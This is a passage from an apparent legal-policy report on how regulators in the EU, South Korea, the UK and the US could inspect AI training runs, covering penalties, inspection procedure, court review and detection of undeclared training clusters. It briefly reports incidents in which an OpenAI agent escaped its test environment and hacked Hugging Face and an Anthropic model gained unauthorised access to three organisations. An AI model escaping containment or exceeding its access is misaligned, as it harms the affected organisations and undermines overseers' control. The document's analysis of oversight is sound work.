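Demanding access still has advantages over a visit. The provider has to make the arrangements, including with the company that hosts its machines. The implementing regulation forbids technical "or other constraints" that would materially hinder the evaluation, which could well cover a restrictive hosting contract. An evaluator with employee-level access to the storage system could read the job logs and list the checkpoints without travelling. But the provider controls what the evaluator sees. An evaluator logged in to one cluster would learn nothing about a second one and could not reliably count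 chips.

"Hosting" also doesn't clearly describe a training run in progress. The word usually refers to running a finished model for customers, on machines that may be in a different country from those that trained it. The Commission could argue that a training cluster hosts the half-trained model stored on it. It could also request the training logs under Article 91, which would not require that argument.

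### Penalties for refusal

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is the same whether the provider breaks its duties under the Act, does not answer a request for information, gives a false or incomplete answer, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93.

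Press accounts often leave out part of this rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* mentions only the 3 per cent, while *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives both figures. The fixed amount of €15 million is higher than 3 per cent of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A new developer still training its first model, with no sales, could face a fine of €15 million even though 3 per cent of its turnover would be zero.

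| | AI systems under Article 75a | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes, within the EU | Not mentioned |
| Order to keep records | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Maximum fine for refusal | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for a false answer | 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
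| Daily penalties | Up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover | None in Article 101 |

For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies in each case. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that refused an inspection under Article 75a could face a fine of €600 million and, if a formal decision had ordered the inspection, further penalties of about €2.7 million a day. Refusing for all 181 days of the example run would add roughly €500 million. If the developer refused to open a model for evaluation, it would risk only the €600 million fine.

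Article 101 of the EU AI Act provides only for fines, although the implementing regulation refers to periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits. Without daily penalties, a model provider that already expected a fine would lose little more by holding out for another month, and the training run might end in that time.

The company usually could not escape the fine by delaying. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission has proposed similar rules for AI systems. Under those rules, six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, with the same ten-year limit, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

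### The first investigations

The AI Office has so far relied on written questions. Its first requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The title is a little misleading, because a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the rules on models do not provide for simple requests. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding.

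In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both developers had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading providers, the Commission also asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

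According to Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No inspection under Article 75a had become public by early December.

An inspection might have been useful in these cases, because the AI Office wants to know how the companies contained their models, and a written description of a test environment is hard to verify from Brussels. However, the Article 75a power covers only premises in the EU, and both companies are based in California. The AI Office could visit their European offices and ask staff there for records, but it could not enter an American data centre.

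### The research exemption

The investigations have exposed a disagreement about when in a model's development the AI Act starts to apply. The answer also determines whether the AI Office can examine a training run in progress. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

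Training is development in the ordinary sense of the word, so a developer has a good argument that a run in progress is exempt. The developer could also argue that it is not yet a provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

Article 52 provides the main argument against reading Article 2(8) as excluding everything before release. It sets a two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a large model. Because the two weeks can start before the model passes the threshold, the legislators must have expected some notices to arrive during training. If the exclusion were that broad, a developer could ignore the deadline until the day it put the model on sale.

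The Commission supports the broader reading. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until they retire the model. But a Commission official interpreted the rules more narrowly when discussing the hacking incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

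The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the duties begin with pre-training, they should also cover the tests that follow it. The official may have been describing when the Commission would choose to enforce the rules, not when the duties begin. Or the Commission may consider the test exempt, but not the provider's poor assessment of its risks. Bloomberg's sources describe a theory of that kind, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

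Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. This is a difficulty for the Commission, but a less serious one for a notice under Article 52 than for a hacking incident, because the article ties the notice to an amount of computation that the developer reaches during training.

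### A run in progress

Suppose the operator of the example run intends to sell the model in Europe. The run passes 10^25 operations on day 18, so the operator must notify the Commission by day 32 at the latest. In practice the deadline would be earlier, because a company that has booked 16,000 chips for six months knows from the start that it will pass the threshold. The two-week notification period could even end before training begins.

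If the Commission received no notice, it could ask the operator for its logs and chip-hours under Article 91. It could also, on its own initiative, classify the model as having systemic risk. The operator would probably have to answer, though it could invoke Article 2(8) and take the dispute to court. During the dispute, none of the AI Office's powers over models would clearly allow it to order the operator to keep its logs. It could use the retention power in Article 75a only if the logs were relevant to a system that the operator already provided.

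The EU AI Act probably does not cover a training run if the operator will use the model only internally, because the main duties apply only once a model is placed on the market. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a product or service for others. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to such a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research would have a strong case for that exception.

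The Act's rules on AI systems may apply after training if a company builds the model into an internal tool in the EU, because a company that supplies a system for its own use there puts it into service. Those rules would cover the tool and how staff used it, but would not make the earlier training run reportable. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover some of the training runs that governments might care about most.

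A developer could try to exploit this by describing a commercial model as a research project until shortly before release. The Commission could check that claim against the company's budgets, customer contracts and messages to investors, but it would first need enough information to justify requesting them. A law covering every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, would avoid the problem.

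### Runs in rented data centres

Even if Article 75a applies, inspectors may have trouble entering a data centre that the operator rents, because the Act's definition of an operator leaves out hosts. On a strict reading, premises "of the operator concerned" include the operator's office but not the host's building.

The AI Office could answer by citing the 2019 product safety regulation, which allows authorities to enter premises that a company *uses* for its business. Article 75a refers to that power as the basis for its own inspections. A developer that trains a model on 16,000 rented chips uses the building that contains them, so under this broader reading the host would have to admit inspectors to the parts of the building where those chips are.

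The amendment's preamble weakens this argument. Under the preamble, if the legislators have written a specific version of a general power for the AI Office, the Office may not use the general version to get around the specific version's limits. The host could argue that Article 75a deliberately replaced "uses" with a narrower phrase. It could also fairly object on the basis of its own rights, because it is not under investigation and has other customers in the building. The strict reading is therefore safer, although a court might accept the broader one if the operator had exclusive control of a separate hall.

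Article 75a expressly allows the AI Office to ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, using that authority's powers under national law. If those powers include entering premises that a company uses, national officials could enter the rented data centre. The host could object that the AI Office was doing indirectly what it may not do itself, but the AI Office could cite Article 75a in response. Because each country has its own procedures, the AI Office would do well to ask early if it expects to need such an inspection.

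The difficulty mostly disappears if the host belongs to the same group as the operator, or is itself under investigation as the provider of an AI system. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres. For other developers, the AI Office could ask the host to admit inspectors voluntarily, but the host might first have to consider its duty of confidentiality to its customer.

### South Korea's power to investigate

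South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT may demand materials from an AI business or send officials to investigate if the ministry finds or suspects certain breaches, or receives a report or complaint about one. If necessary, officials may enter the company's offices and workplaces and examine its books, documents and other items. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

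South Korea's threshold for an inspection is lower than the EU's, because a complaint can be enough. But Article 40 covers only a few duties, including labelling AI-generated content, protecting users of high-impact systems, and managing the safety risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computation. The last is the most relevant to training runs. It requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry.

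A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 total operations and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The example run would reach that figure only on day 181, when training ended. On a literal reading, the safety duties would not apply until then, so officials could not use a suspected breach of them to enter during the run. The ministry could argue that a duty covering the system's whole life must begin earlier, but a threshold based on total operations makes that argument harder.

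The Korean power applies to businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, or that use AI to offer products and services. As with the EU AI Act, it is unclear whether this covers a data centre that only rents out machines or a company that trains a model purely for its own research.

Korean officials must normally follow the country's general law on administrative investigations, which requires seven days' written notice of a visit. They can skip the notice if giving it would allow the company to destroy evidence. This is close to the British rule for data protection inspections and would lead to the same argument about how quickly an operator can delete its logs.

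South Korea's penalties are much weaker than the European ones. The AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000), which would be negligible for a developer that spent hundreds of millions of euros on a training run. The listed offences do not include refusing an inspection. They include disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach, but the ministry must establish the breach before issuing the order.

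The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027 or later. It said it would investigate during this period only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. A suspected error in a company's report on its training computation would probably not qualify.

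## What inspectors may do on site and how their acts are reviewed

European competition officials have entered offices and copied computer records for decades. Their procedure would apply directly if they suspected an AI developer of a competition breach, and it is a close analogy for inspections into other breaches. A training site complicates almost every step because the files are enormous and the operator will want to keep the machines running.

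### Arrival

After showing their identification, inspectors hand over a certified copy of the inspection decision. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), signing for the copy confirms only receipt. The company may call an outside lawyer, but the inspectors can enter and choose offices to work in while they wait. They accept only a short delay before examining records.

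The inspection decision should name the cluster as well as the operator, because the guard at a rented data centre probably works for the host and may not know which customer the decision concerns. The guard should also check who the visitors are by phoning the authority on a number found independently, since posing as an official with a right to copy files would be a very effective way to steal a model's weights.

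Even a short delay is risky when an operator can erase most of its records in minutes. Inspectors would want to secure the accounts before waiting for the lawyer.

### Securing machines and accounts

Inspectors can require the company's staff to block user accounts, provide administrator access and run commands that gather information. They can also have computers disconnected from the network or drives removed, and ask for log files that show how staff carried out each instruction. In 2012 the Commission fined two Czech energy companies a total of €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection in which they failed to block an email account, according to Mondaq.

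Some of these instructions would stop a training run, since disconnecting a single server could halt the whole job. Blocking every account that can delete files, without disconnecting the network between the chips, would be safer. The inspectors could then ask the operator to save a checkpoint and copy the ring buffer before new entries overwrite it.

Deleting records can count as obstruction even if the company was only negligent, and the duty to preserve them continues after the inspectors leave. This could apply to an operator whose software automatically deletes old checkpoints to free up space. If the operator saved a 6-terabyte checkpoint every hour and could delete none of them, it would need another 144 terabytes of storage a day. Inspectors should specify which checkpoints to keep, for example one a day.

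### Pausing the run and testing the model

A power to inspect does not normally include a power to pause the training run. Sealing the server hall under Article 75a would not stop the run immediately, because the machines would keep computing until a part failed. Software can restart most jobs after a failure, but technicians eventually have to replace faulty parts. A long seal could therefore stop the run even without an order to pause it.

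The EU AI Act also gives the AI Office the general powers of product safety authorities, which include requiring a company to end a breach. This power might support an order to stop training if the training itself were unlawful. But the order would be a separate decision with its own reasons, and inspectors could not issue it on the spot.

Inspectors seldom need to pause a run to collect evidence, because they can use its checkpoints. If they did pause the example run, the operator would lose time but keep the model. The 16,000 idle chips would cost about €770,000 a day, at an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour. A judge should have that figure when deciding whether to approve a pause.

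Testing a model differs from reading its records because a test creates new evidence. In the United Kingdom, a warrant under Schedule 15 of the Data Protection Act lets officers operate and test equipment used to process personal data. This arguably covers loading a model onto the site's servers and prompting it. In the EU, the AI Office can order access to an AI system, but an unfinished checkpoint is not a system. A formal model evaluation would be the clearer route, though the AI Act may not apply before release.

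Inspectors can test a model without interrupting training. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3 would fit in the memory of 11 H100-class chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers, a thousandth of the example cluster, would be enough.

### Questioning staff

Inspectors may question any member of staff and record the answers. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the Commission sets a deadline for the company to correct or add to the employee's answers. The correction goes on the file next to the original answer, so an engineer's first account of how long the cluster was training would stay on file even if the legal department later revised it.

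The Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents but not an answer that amounts to admitting a breach. Under that rule, inspectors could require a company to say how many chips it used for training in March, but not that it had broken the reporting rule.

### Copying logs and weights

EU competition officials may copy records but may not seize computers, as the law firm CMS notes in its guide to inspections. They use forensic tools to make an exact duplicate of a disk, including any recoverable deleted files, and search the duplicate instead of the original.

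This works for job logs. If each of the 50 billion readings in the example took up 16 bytes, the full set for one quantity would be 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Checkpoints are harder because copying one hundred of them, at 6 terabytes each, would take more than five days over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

Inspectors can establish the length of a run without taking the weights. They can compute a hash of each checkpoint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and leave the file where it is. If the case later depends on a checkpoint, an expert can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged. The hash does not prove that the operator labelled the checkpoint honestly. It is also useless if the operator deletes the file, so the host or another outsider should hold a copy.

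Leaving the weights on site also reduces the risk of theft. The European Commission wipes its forensic equipment at the end of an inspection, but takes away two encrypted copies of the files it has selected. This practice is sensible for emails, but a regulator that stored the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

Other customers' data needs protection too. Inspectors may search a company's cloud services as well as its own computers, so they could often read the job logs through the operator's account without seeing anyone else's data. If they need the host's records, they could watch its staff extract the entries for one customer. Copying the whole disk of a physical server that several customers share would be hard to justify.

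### Passwords and self-incrimination

Inspectors can do little with copied data they cannot decrypt. In EU competition cases, a company that has to submit to an inspection also has a duty of active cooperation and must make available all information on the subject of the investigation, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). A company that handed over encrypted logs but kept the key would struggle to argue that it had met this duty.

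In the United Kingdom, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets an authority that has lawfully obtained encrypted material require whoever has the key to disclose it or decrypt the material, usually with a judge's permission. The authority must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key, the demand must be necessary and proportionate, and there must be no other reasonably practicable way to read the material. If a company holds the key, the notice normally goes to a senior officer. Anyone who knowingly disobeys the notice can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

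Two suspects argued in 2008 that such notices violated their right not to incriminate themselves. The English Court of Appeal largely disagreed. It compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists whether or not its owner wants to hand it over. It accepted that a person's knowledge of the key might incriminate them, but held that the trial judge could exclude evidence of that knowledge if using it would be unfair.

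In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but companies don't have this protection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps company records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee personally. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employee handed over the records. An agency with a valid subpoena could therefore demand readable job logs from the operator, and the operator would have to find someone able to decrypt them.

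The law is less clear when prosecutors want a password that an individual suspect has memorised. The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed orders to unlock a device when the state could already show that the suspect knew the password, but the highest courts of Pennsylvania and Indiana have ruled for suspects who refused. An authority investigating a training run should address its order to the company if it can. It should also find out early who holds the keys, because neither country's law helps once someone has destroyed them.

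### Privilege, trade secrets and sealed copies

Some files on a training site will contain confidential legal advice. EU competition law protects a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence, but not advice from its in-house lawyers. English and American law generally protect both. Inspectors in Brussels might therefore be allowed to read an in-house lawyer's memo about whether to report a training run, while inspectors in London might not.

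Deciding whether a document is privileged is difficult because someone has to look at it. In a case about the chemical company Akzo Nobel, the EU courts held that if inspectors and the company disagree, the inspectors may put a copy in a sealed envelope without reading it. The Commission can then rule on the claim, and the company can challenge the ruling in court before anyone opens the envelope.

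Inspectors also use sealed envelopes when they run out of time. They can leave the unsearched copy with the company and return later, or take it to Brussels, where the company may attend the opening and the rest of the search and can claim back the extra cost.

A set of checkpoints is too large to seal in an envelope, but encryption can serve the same purpose. The operator could copy the disputed files to separate storage in the data centre and encrypt them with a key split between itself and the authority. Neither could then read or alter the copy alone, and a court could order both to combine their halves of the key. A third party should control the storage so that neither can destroy the copy. Training could then continue during the dispute.

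Trade secrets get weaker protection than legal advice. A company generally cannot withhold a document from EU inspectors on the ground that it is commercially sensitive, but officials must keep it confidential. In cases about general-purpose models, the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 requires a company that submits a document to mark its secrets and justify each claim. Otherwise, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. If a developer under investigation asks to see the file, the regulation allows only outside lawyers and experts the developer has named in advance to read the unredacted version. They may not pass on the contents, which could include a rival's complaint or a host's prices.

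Under the same regulation, the Commission must consider whether the experts who evaluate models for it have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an expert who is not independent. Few people can interpret the logs of a large training run, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a similar rule for on-site inspections would probably disqualify some of the best candidates.

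### Broken seals and deleted messages

Officials write a minute when they seal a room and another on the state of the seal when they remove it. The company is responsible for the seal in between. In May 2006 Commission inspectors sealed a room in the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON Energie overnight, and in the morning the word "VOID" was visible on the seal. E.ON suggested innocent causes, including vibration and a cleaning product. The Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008 without having to prove that anyone had entered the room, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2012. Server halls vibrate constantly and technicians need to get in, so inspectors there would do better to seal individual cabinets.

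During an inspection of fragrance makers in March 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the inspection. The European Commission fined IFF €15.9 million (*Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*, 2024). The Commission had halved the fine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Fine a warning on ‘dawn raid’ data deletions* (2024).

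Each of these fines was about 0.15 per cent of the company's annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the same share would be €30 million. That is more than the cost of leaving the example cluster idle for a month, so an honest operator would not obstruct an inspection just to save machine time. But an operator whose logs could lead to a ban on its model, or to a much larger fine for the original breach, might well accept a €30 million fine to keep them from inspectors.

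The legal maximum is much higher, at €200 million under competition law and €600 million under Article 75a. Those amounts might deter a developer that expected the authority to impose them. Daily penalties under Article 75c of the Act put pressure on a developer that keeps refusing, but they cannot restore a deleted checkpoint.

Prison is probably a better deterrent for the person who might destroy the records. Under the British Competition Act, intentionally destroying documents that the Competition and Markets Authority has required can lead to up to two years in prison. American federal law allows up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

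Under Italian tax law, a company that refuses to produce documents cannot rely on them later in its own defence, and the tax authority may estimate its income from other data. A law on training runs could likewise let the authority presume, if logs disappeared, that every chip had been training for the whole period. The operator in the running example would then have to rebut a presumption of 10^26 operations without the logs, which would have been its best evidence.

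### Review under the European Convention

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the home and correspondence. It binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, so it would apply to an inspection of a training site in any of them. In three judgments, the European Court of Human Rights has explained how far a court's review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant.

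The first case concerned three French road-building companies, including Colas Est. In 1985 competition officials entered their offices without a warrant and seized documents, in an operation that gathered several thousand documents in all. In its 2002 judgment, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the court held for the first time that a company's business premises could count as its "home". It accepted that the authorities needed to stop evidence from disappearing. But the law had let officials decide the number, length and scale of inspections without involving a judge, and the court found that this violated Article 8.

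In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), staff at a Czech bakery company refused to let inspectors read all their emails, and the competition authority fined the company 300,000 koruna, about €11,500. The head of the authority had authorised the inspection, and the company could challenge it only as part of appeals about other matters. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2014), the Strasbourg court held that effective review afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant, but that the Czech courts had never examined whether the inspection was necessary or what its length and scope should have been. The law also did not provide for destroying copies.

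The vote was four to three, as Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic* notes, and the authority suspended its inspections. In March 2015, it announced that it would resume them, although Parliament had not changed the law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*. The judgment had left open the option of better court review.

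In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), 13 businesses complained about tax inspections. Local officials had authorised the inspections, and Italian law did not require these officials to give reasons. Some authorisations cited only the revenue police's own initiative. The court rejected all three remedies that the government pointed to. The tax courts could consider an inspection only if it led to a tax demand, possibly years later. The government could not show that the civil courts had ever helped a business in this position, and the taxpayers' ombudsman could only make recommendations.

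The court found a systemic problem and told Italy to change its law. It found the same violation again in December 2025, according to Law and Pluralism's *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy* (2025). Italy had amended its rules earlier that year, but Rovagnati (2025), in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU*, argues that the amendment is insufficient.

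The cases suggest that court review after an inspection is enough if the company is guaranteed to get it promptly, whatever the inspection's outcome. The court must be able to examine the facts behind the inspection, including its necessity and scope, and its ruling must bind the authority. Article 75a seems likely to meet this standard, because a company can challenge the AI Office's decision directly in the EU courts. JD Supra reports that in the Deutsche Bahn case, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission does not need a judge's approval before a competition inspection.

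In *Italgomme*, the court was also willing to accept routine inspections of businesses selected by size or risk, provided the criteria bound the officials. It worried that outsiders could not check which businesses the officials actually visited. An AI regulator could address both concerns by choosing sites by lot under a published rule and later publishing a list of the sites it had visited.

Later review still cannot repair some kinds of harm at a training site. A court cannot recall leaked weights or give back the weeks a developer lost to a competitor during an unlawful pause. Even where the Convention does not require it, a legislature should make officials get a judge's approval before they remove weights or stop a run, and should rely on later review when they copy logs.

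### Evidence taken unlawfully

Evidence from an inspection may still be used against a company that wins in Strasbourg. Colas Est and the other two companies received €5,000 each plus some of their costs, but the court refused to refund their fines of 14 million francs, about €2.1 million. After *Delta Pekárny*, the Czech courts reconsidered the bakery inspections, found them lawful and upheld cartel fines of 52.8 million koruna, according to Mondaq.

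Jurisdictions differ on whether evidence from an unlawful search can be used. English judges may exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, but an unlawful search alone is not enough. American criminal courts generally exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search unless officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid. The Supreme Court refused in 1984 to extend this rule to civil deportation hearings, so a developer facing only a regulatory fine could not be sure it would apply. EU competition law is stricter, since the Commission cannot use anything it collected under an annulled decision.

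If the decision was valid but inspectors went beyond its subject, the company has to detect this itself. It may review the files they have selected before these go into the case file and object to irrelevant ones. The Wolters Kluwer commentary on Deutsche Bahn advises defence lawyers to monitor the search very closely. A lawyer can watch an inspector search an email inbox but cannot follow a program searching billions of log entries, so the better safeguard is an automatic record of every command the inspectors run. In model evaluations, however, the Commission can have logging switched off, which could leave the developer unable to show that the evaluators exceeded their permitted scope. An outside custodian could keep the record sealed and open it only if a court asked.

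## Training at undeclared sites or under a false description

Covert training can take place at an undeclared site, or in a known data centre where someone has misdescribed the work. To enter an undeclared site, the authority must explain why it chose that building rather than the many others that use as much electricity. Nobody disputes that a known data centre is full of chips, so there the authority must explain why it thinks they are training a model. American rules on surveillance and search warrants already apply in both cases. The methods for detecting covert training come mostly from research on future treaties.

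### Signals and their innocent explanations

Every signal researchers have proposed also has innocent explanations, and collecting some of these signals may itself require a warrant. The last column of the table gives the likely legal position in the United States.

| Signal | What it can show | Innocent explanations | Is collecting it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | A building with unusual cooling equipment | A factory or an ordinary data centre | Probably not |
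| Heat images | Whether machines are running | Cryptocurrency mining, industrial processes | Probably not for a business, but yes for a home |
| Electricity records | A high, steady load | Cryptocurrency mining, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Probably not, but privacy statutes may apply |
| Chip sales and supplier records | Who bought the chips, and sometimes where they went | Resale, scientific computing, running finished models | Probably not |
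| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours a customer used | Scientific computing, running finished models | Probably not, but less certain since June 2026 |
| A whistleblower's account | What the machines were doing | A mistake or a grudge | Not if the person acts unprompted |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. Such sites need large cooling towers, but only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. A row of towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres is therefore suspicious. The 20-megawatt site in the running example is large enough to stand out in this way. Smaller data centres have cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or hotel.

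Electricity records are more ambiguous because AI clusters and cryptocurrency mines both draw a high load that hardly changes between day and night. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, nearly four times that of the example site.

Chip records can show that somebody has the means to train a model. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for some 60 clusters of the example's size. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. But a missing shipment does not identify a building, so to justify entry, an authority would need to connect the chips to the site,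 for instance through a delivery address.

Detection research mostly measures how many hidden sites a method finds, but a judge also needs to know how many innocent sites it flags.

### When watching a site is itself a search

If collecting a signal counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, the authority may need a warrant to collect it before it has enough evidence to get one. The Supreme Court has given regulators considerable freedom to watch industrial sites from outside. In 1978 Dow Chemical allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect power plants at its 2,000-acre site in Michigan, but later refused a second visit. The agency then hired a photographer to fly over the site with a mapping camera, without seeking a warrant or telling the company.

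In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Environmental Protection Agency did not conduct a search when it photographed a chemical plant from the air. The Court reasoned that the open parts of the site were more like a field than a private garden, and that the camera was commercially available. The agency needed no specific power to take photographs, because a general power to investigate usually includes ordinary methods of observation. An AI regulator with such a power could probably buy satellite images on the same basis. But the Court noted that the inside of covered buildings remains protected, and that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require a warrant.

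Heat images are harder to classify because the heat comes from inside the building. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent in a parked car used a thermal imager to scan the home of an Oregon man who was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. The U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that this was a search because the agent had used a device not in general public use to learn details of a home that he could otherwise have learned only by going in.

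The ruling in *Kyllo* probably does not protect a data centre from thermal imaging. The Court distinguished Dow's site because an industrial complex does not have the same protection as a home. Thermal imaging has also become much easier to buy. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images that show when a data centre starts operating. The operator could still argue that heat from the roof reveals activity inside a covered building. Officials who wanted to scan an engineer's garage would be in much the same position as the agent in *Kyllo* and should get a warrant first.

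Privacy statutes may separately protect electricity records. According to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs, a public utility in Sacramento searched its customers' data for signs of cannabis growing for more than a decade and gave the police more than 33,000 tips. The police regularly requested data on whole postal districts without suspecting anyone in particular. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop, because a California statute protects such data unless there is an ongoing investigation. The court rejected a separate claim under the search clause of the state constitution.

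An authority that asked a California utility to list every site with a high, steady load would probably face the same objection. It could instead ask about a single site if satellite images gave it a reason to, or the legislature could require utilities to report all loads above a certain size.

The law on obtaining cloud bills is less settled than it was a year ago. In *United States v. Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a suspect's phone location data from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. A bill for chip-hours reveals much less about anyone's private life than a record of their movements, so an authority can probably still obtain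 the bill without a warrant. If it already has enough evidence for a warrant, applying for one would be safer.

If officials ask a whistleblower to go back and copy their employer's job logs, the whistleblower may count as a government agent, as a cloud provider can, and the copying could then be an unlawful search.

### How much a flagged site proves

Suppose 5 of 1,000 large industrial sites contain a cluster that their operators have illegally failed to declare. A detector that uses heat images flags 80 per cent of these sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 4 sites with an undeclared cluster and about 20 without one, so about 17 per cent of the flagged sites have one. Most of the alarms are false because sites without an undeclared cluster are so much more common.

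The authority could then check chip deliveries. The strength of this second signal depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears at guilty sites than at innocent ones. If delivery records point to 60 per cent of guilty sites and 3 per cent of innocent ones, the ratio is 20:

- Odds of guilt after the heat image: 4 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 0.2
- Odds after the delivery records: 0.2 × 20 ≈ 4, or about 80 per cent

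| Sites | Guilty | Innocent | Chance that a site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by heat | 4 | 19.9 | 17% |
| Flagged by heat and deliveries | 2.4 | 0.6 | 80% |

Inspectors who required both signals would visit about three sites and rarely disturb an innocent company. They would also miss about half of the hidden clusters.

Courts do not set a fixed percentage for any of the legal standards. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three after none admitted owning the drug. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of the men and described probable cause as incapable of "quantification into percentages". The Court thought it reasonable to infer that the men were working together, so the ruling does not mean that a one-in-three chance is always enough.

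*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of American trial judges, found that the figures they gave for probable cause varied widely. Overall, they put it at nearly the same level as the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Kerr (2011) noted that scholars and lower courts have also suggested figures without reaching a consensus.

On any of these views, 17 per cent is probably too low for a criminal search, while 80 per cent would be enough if hiding the cluster were a crime. A search at 17 per cent is more defensible under "reasonable grounds to suspect" or the EU test of sufficiently serious indications, because neither requires a breach to be probable. In the United States, Congress could also order inspections of every flagged site under a neutral plan, and an administrative warrant would then need no further evidence against each owner. About five in six of those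 inspections would find nothing, which is a good reason to check delivery records first.

The calculation depends on how many sites hide a cluster, which nobody knows. If only 1 site in 1,000 did, a site flagged for heat would have a 4 per cent chance of hiding one, and a site flagged by both signals would have a 44 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent. Electricity records would add little to a heat image, because a cryptocurrency mine that gives off a lot of heat also uses a lot of power.

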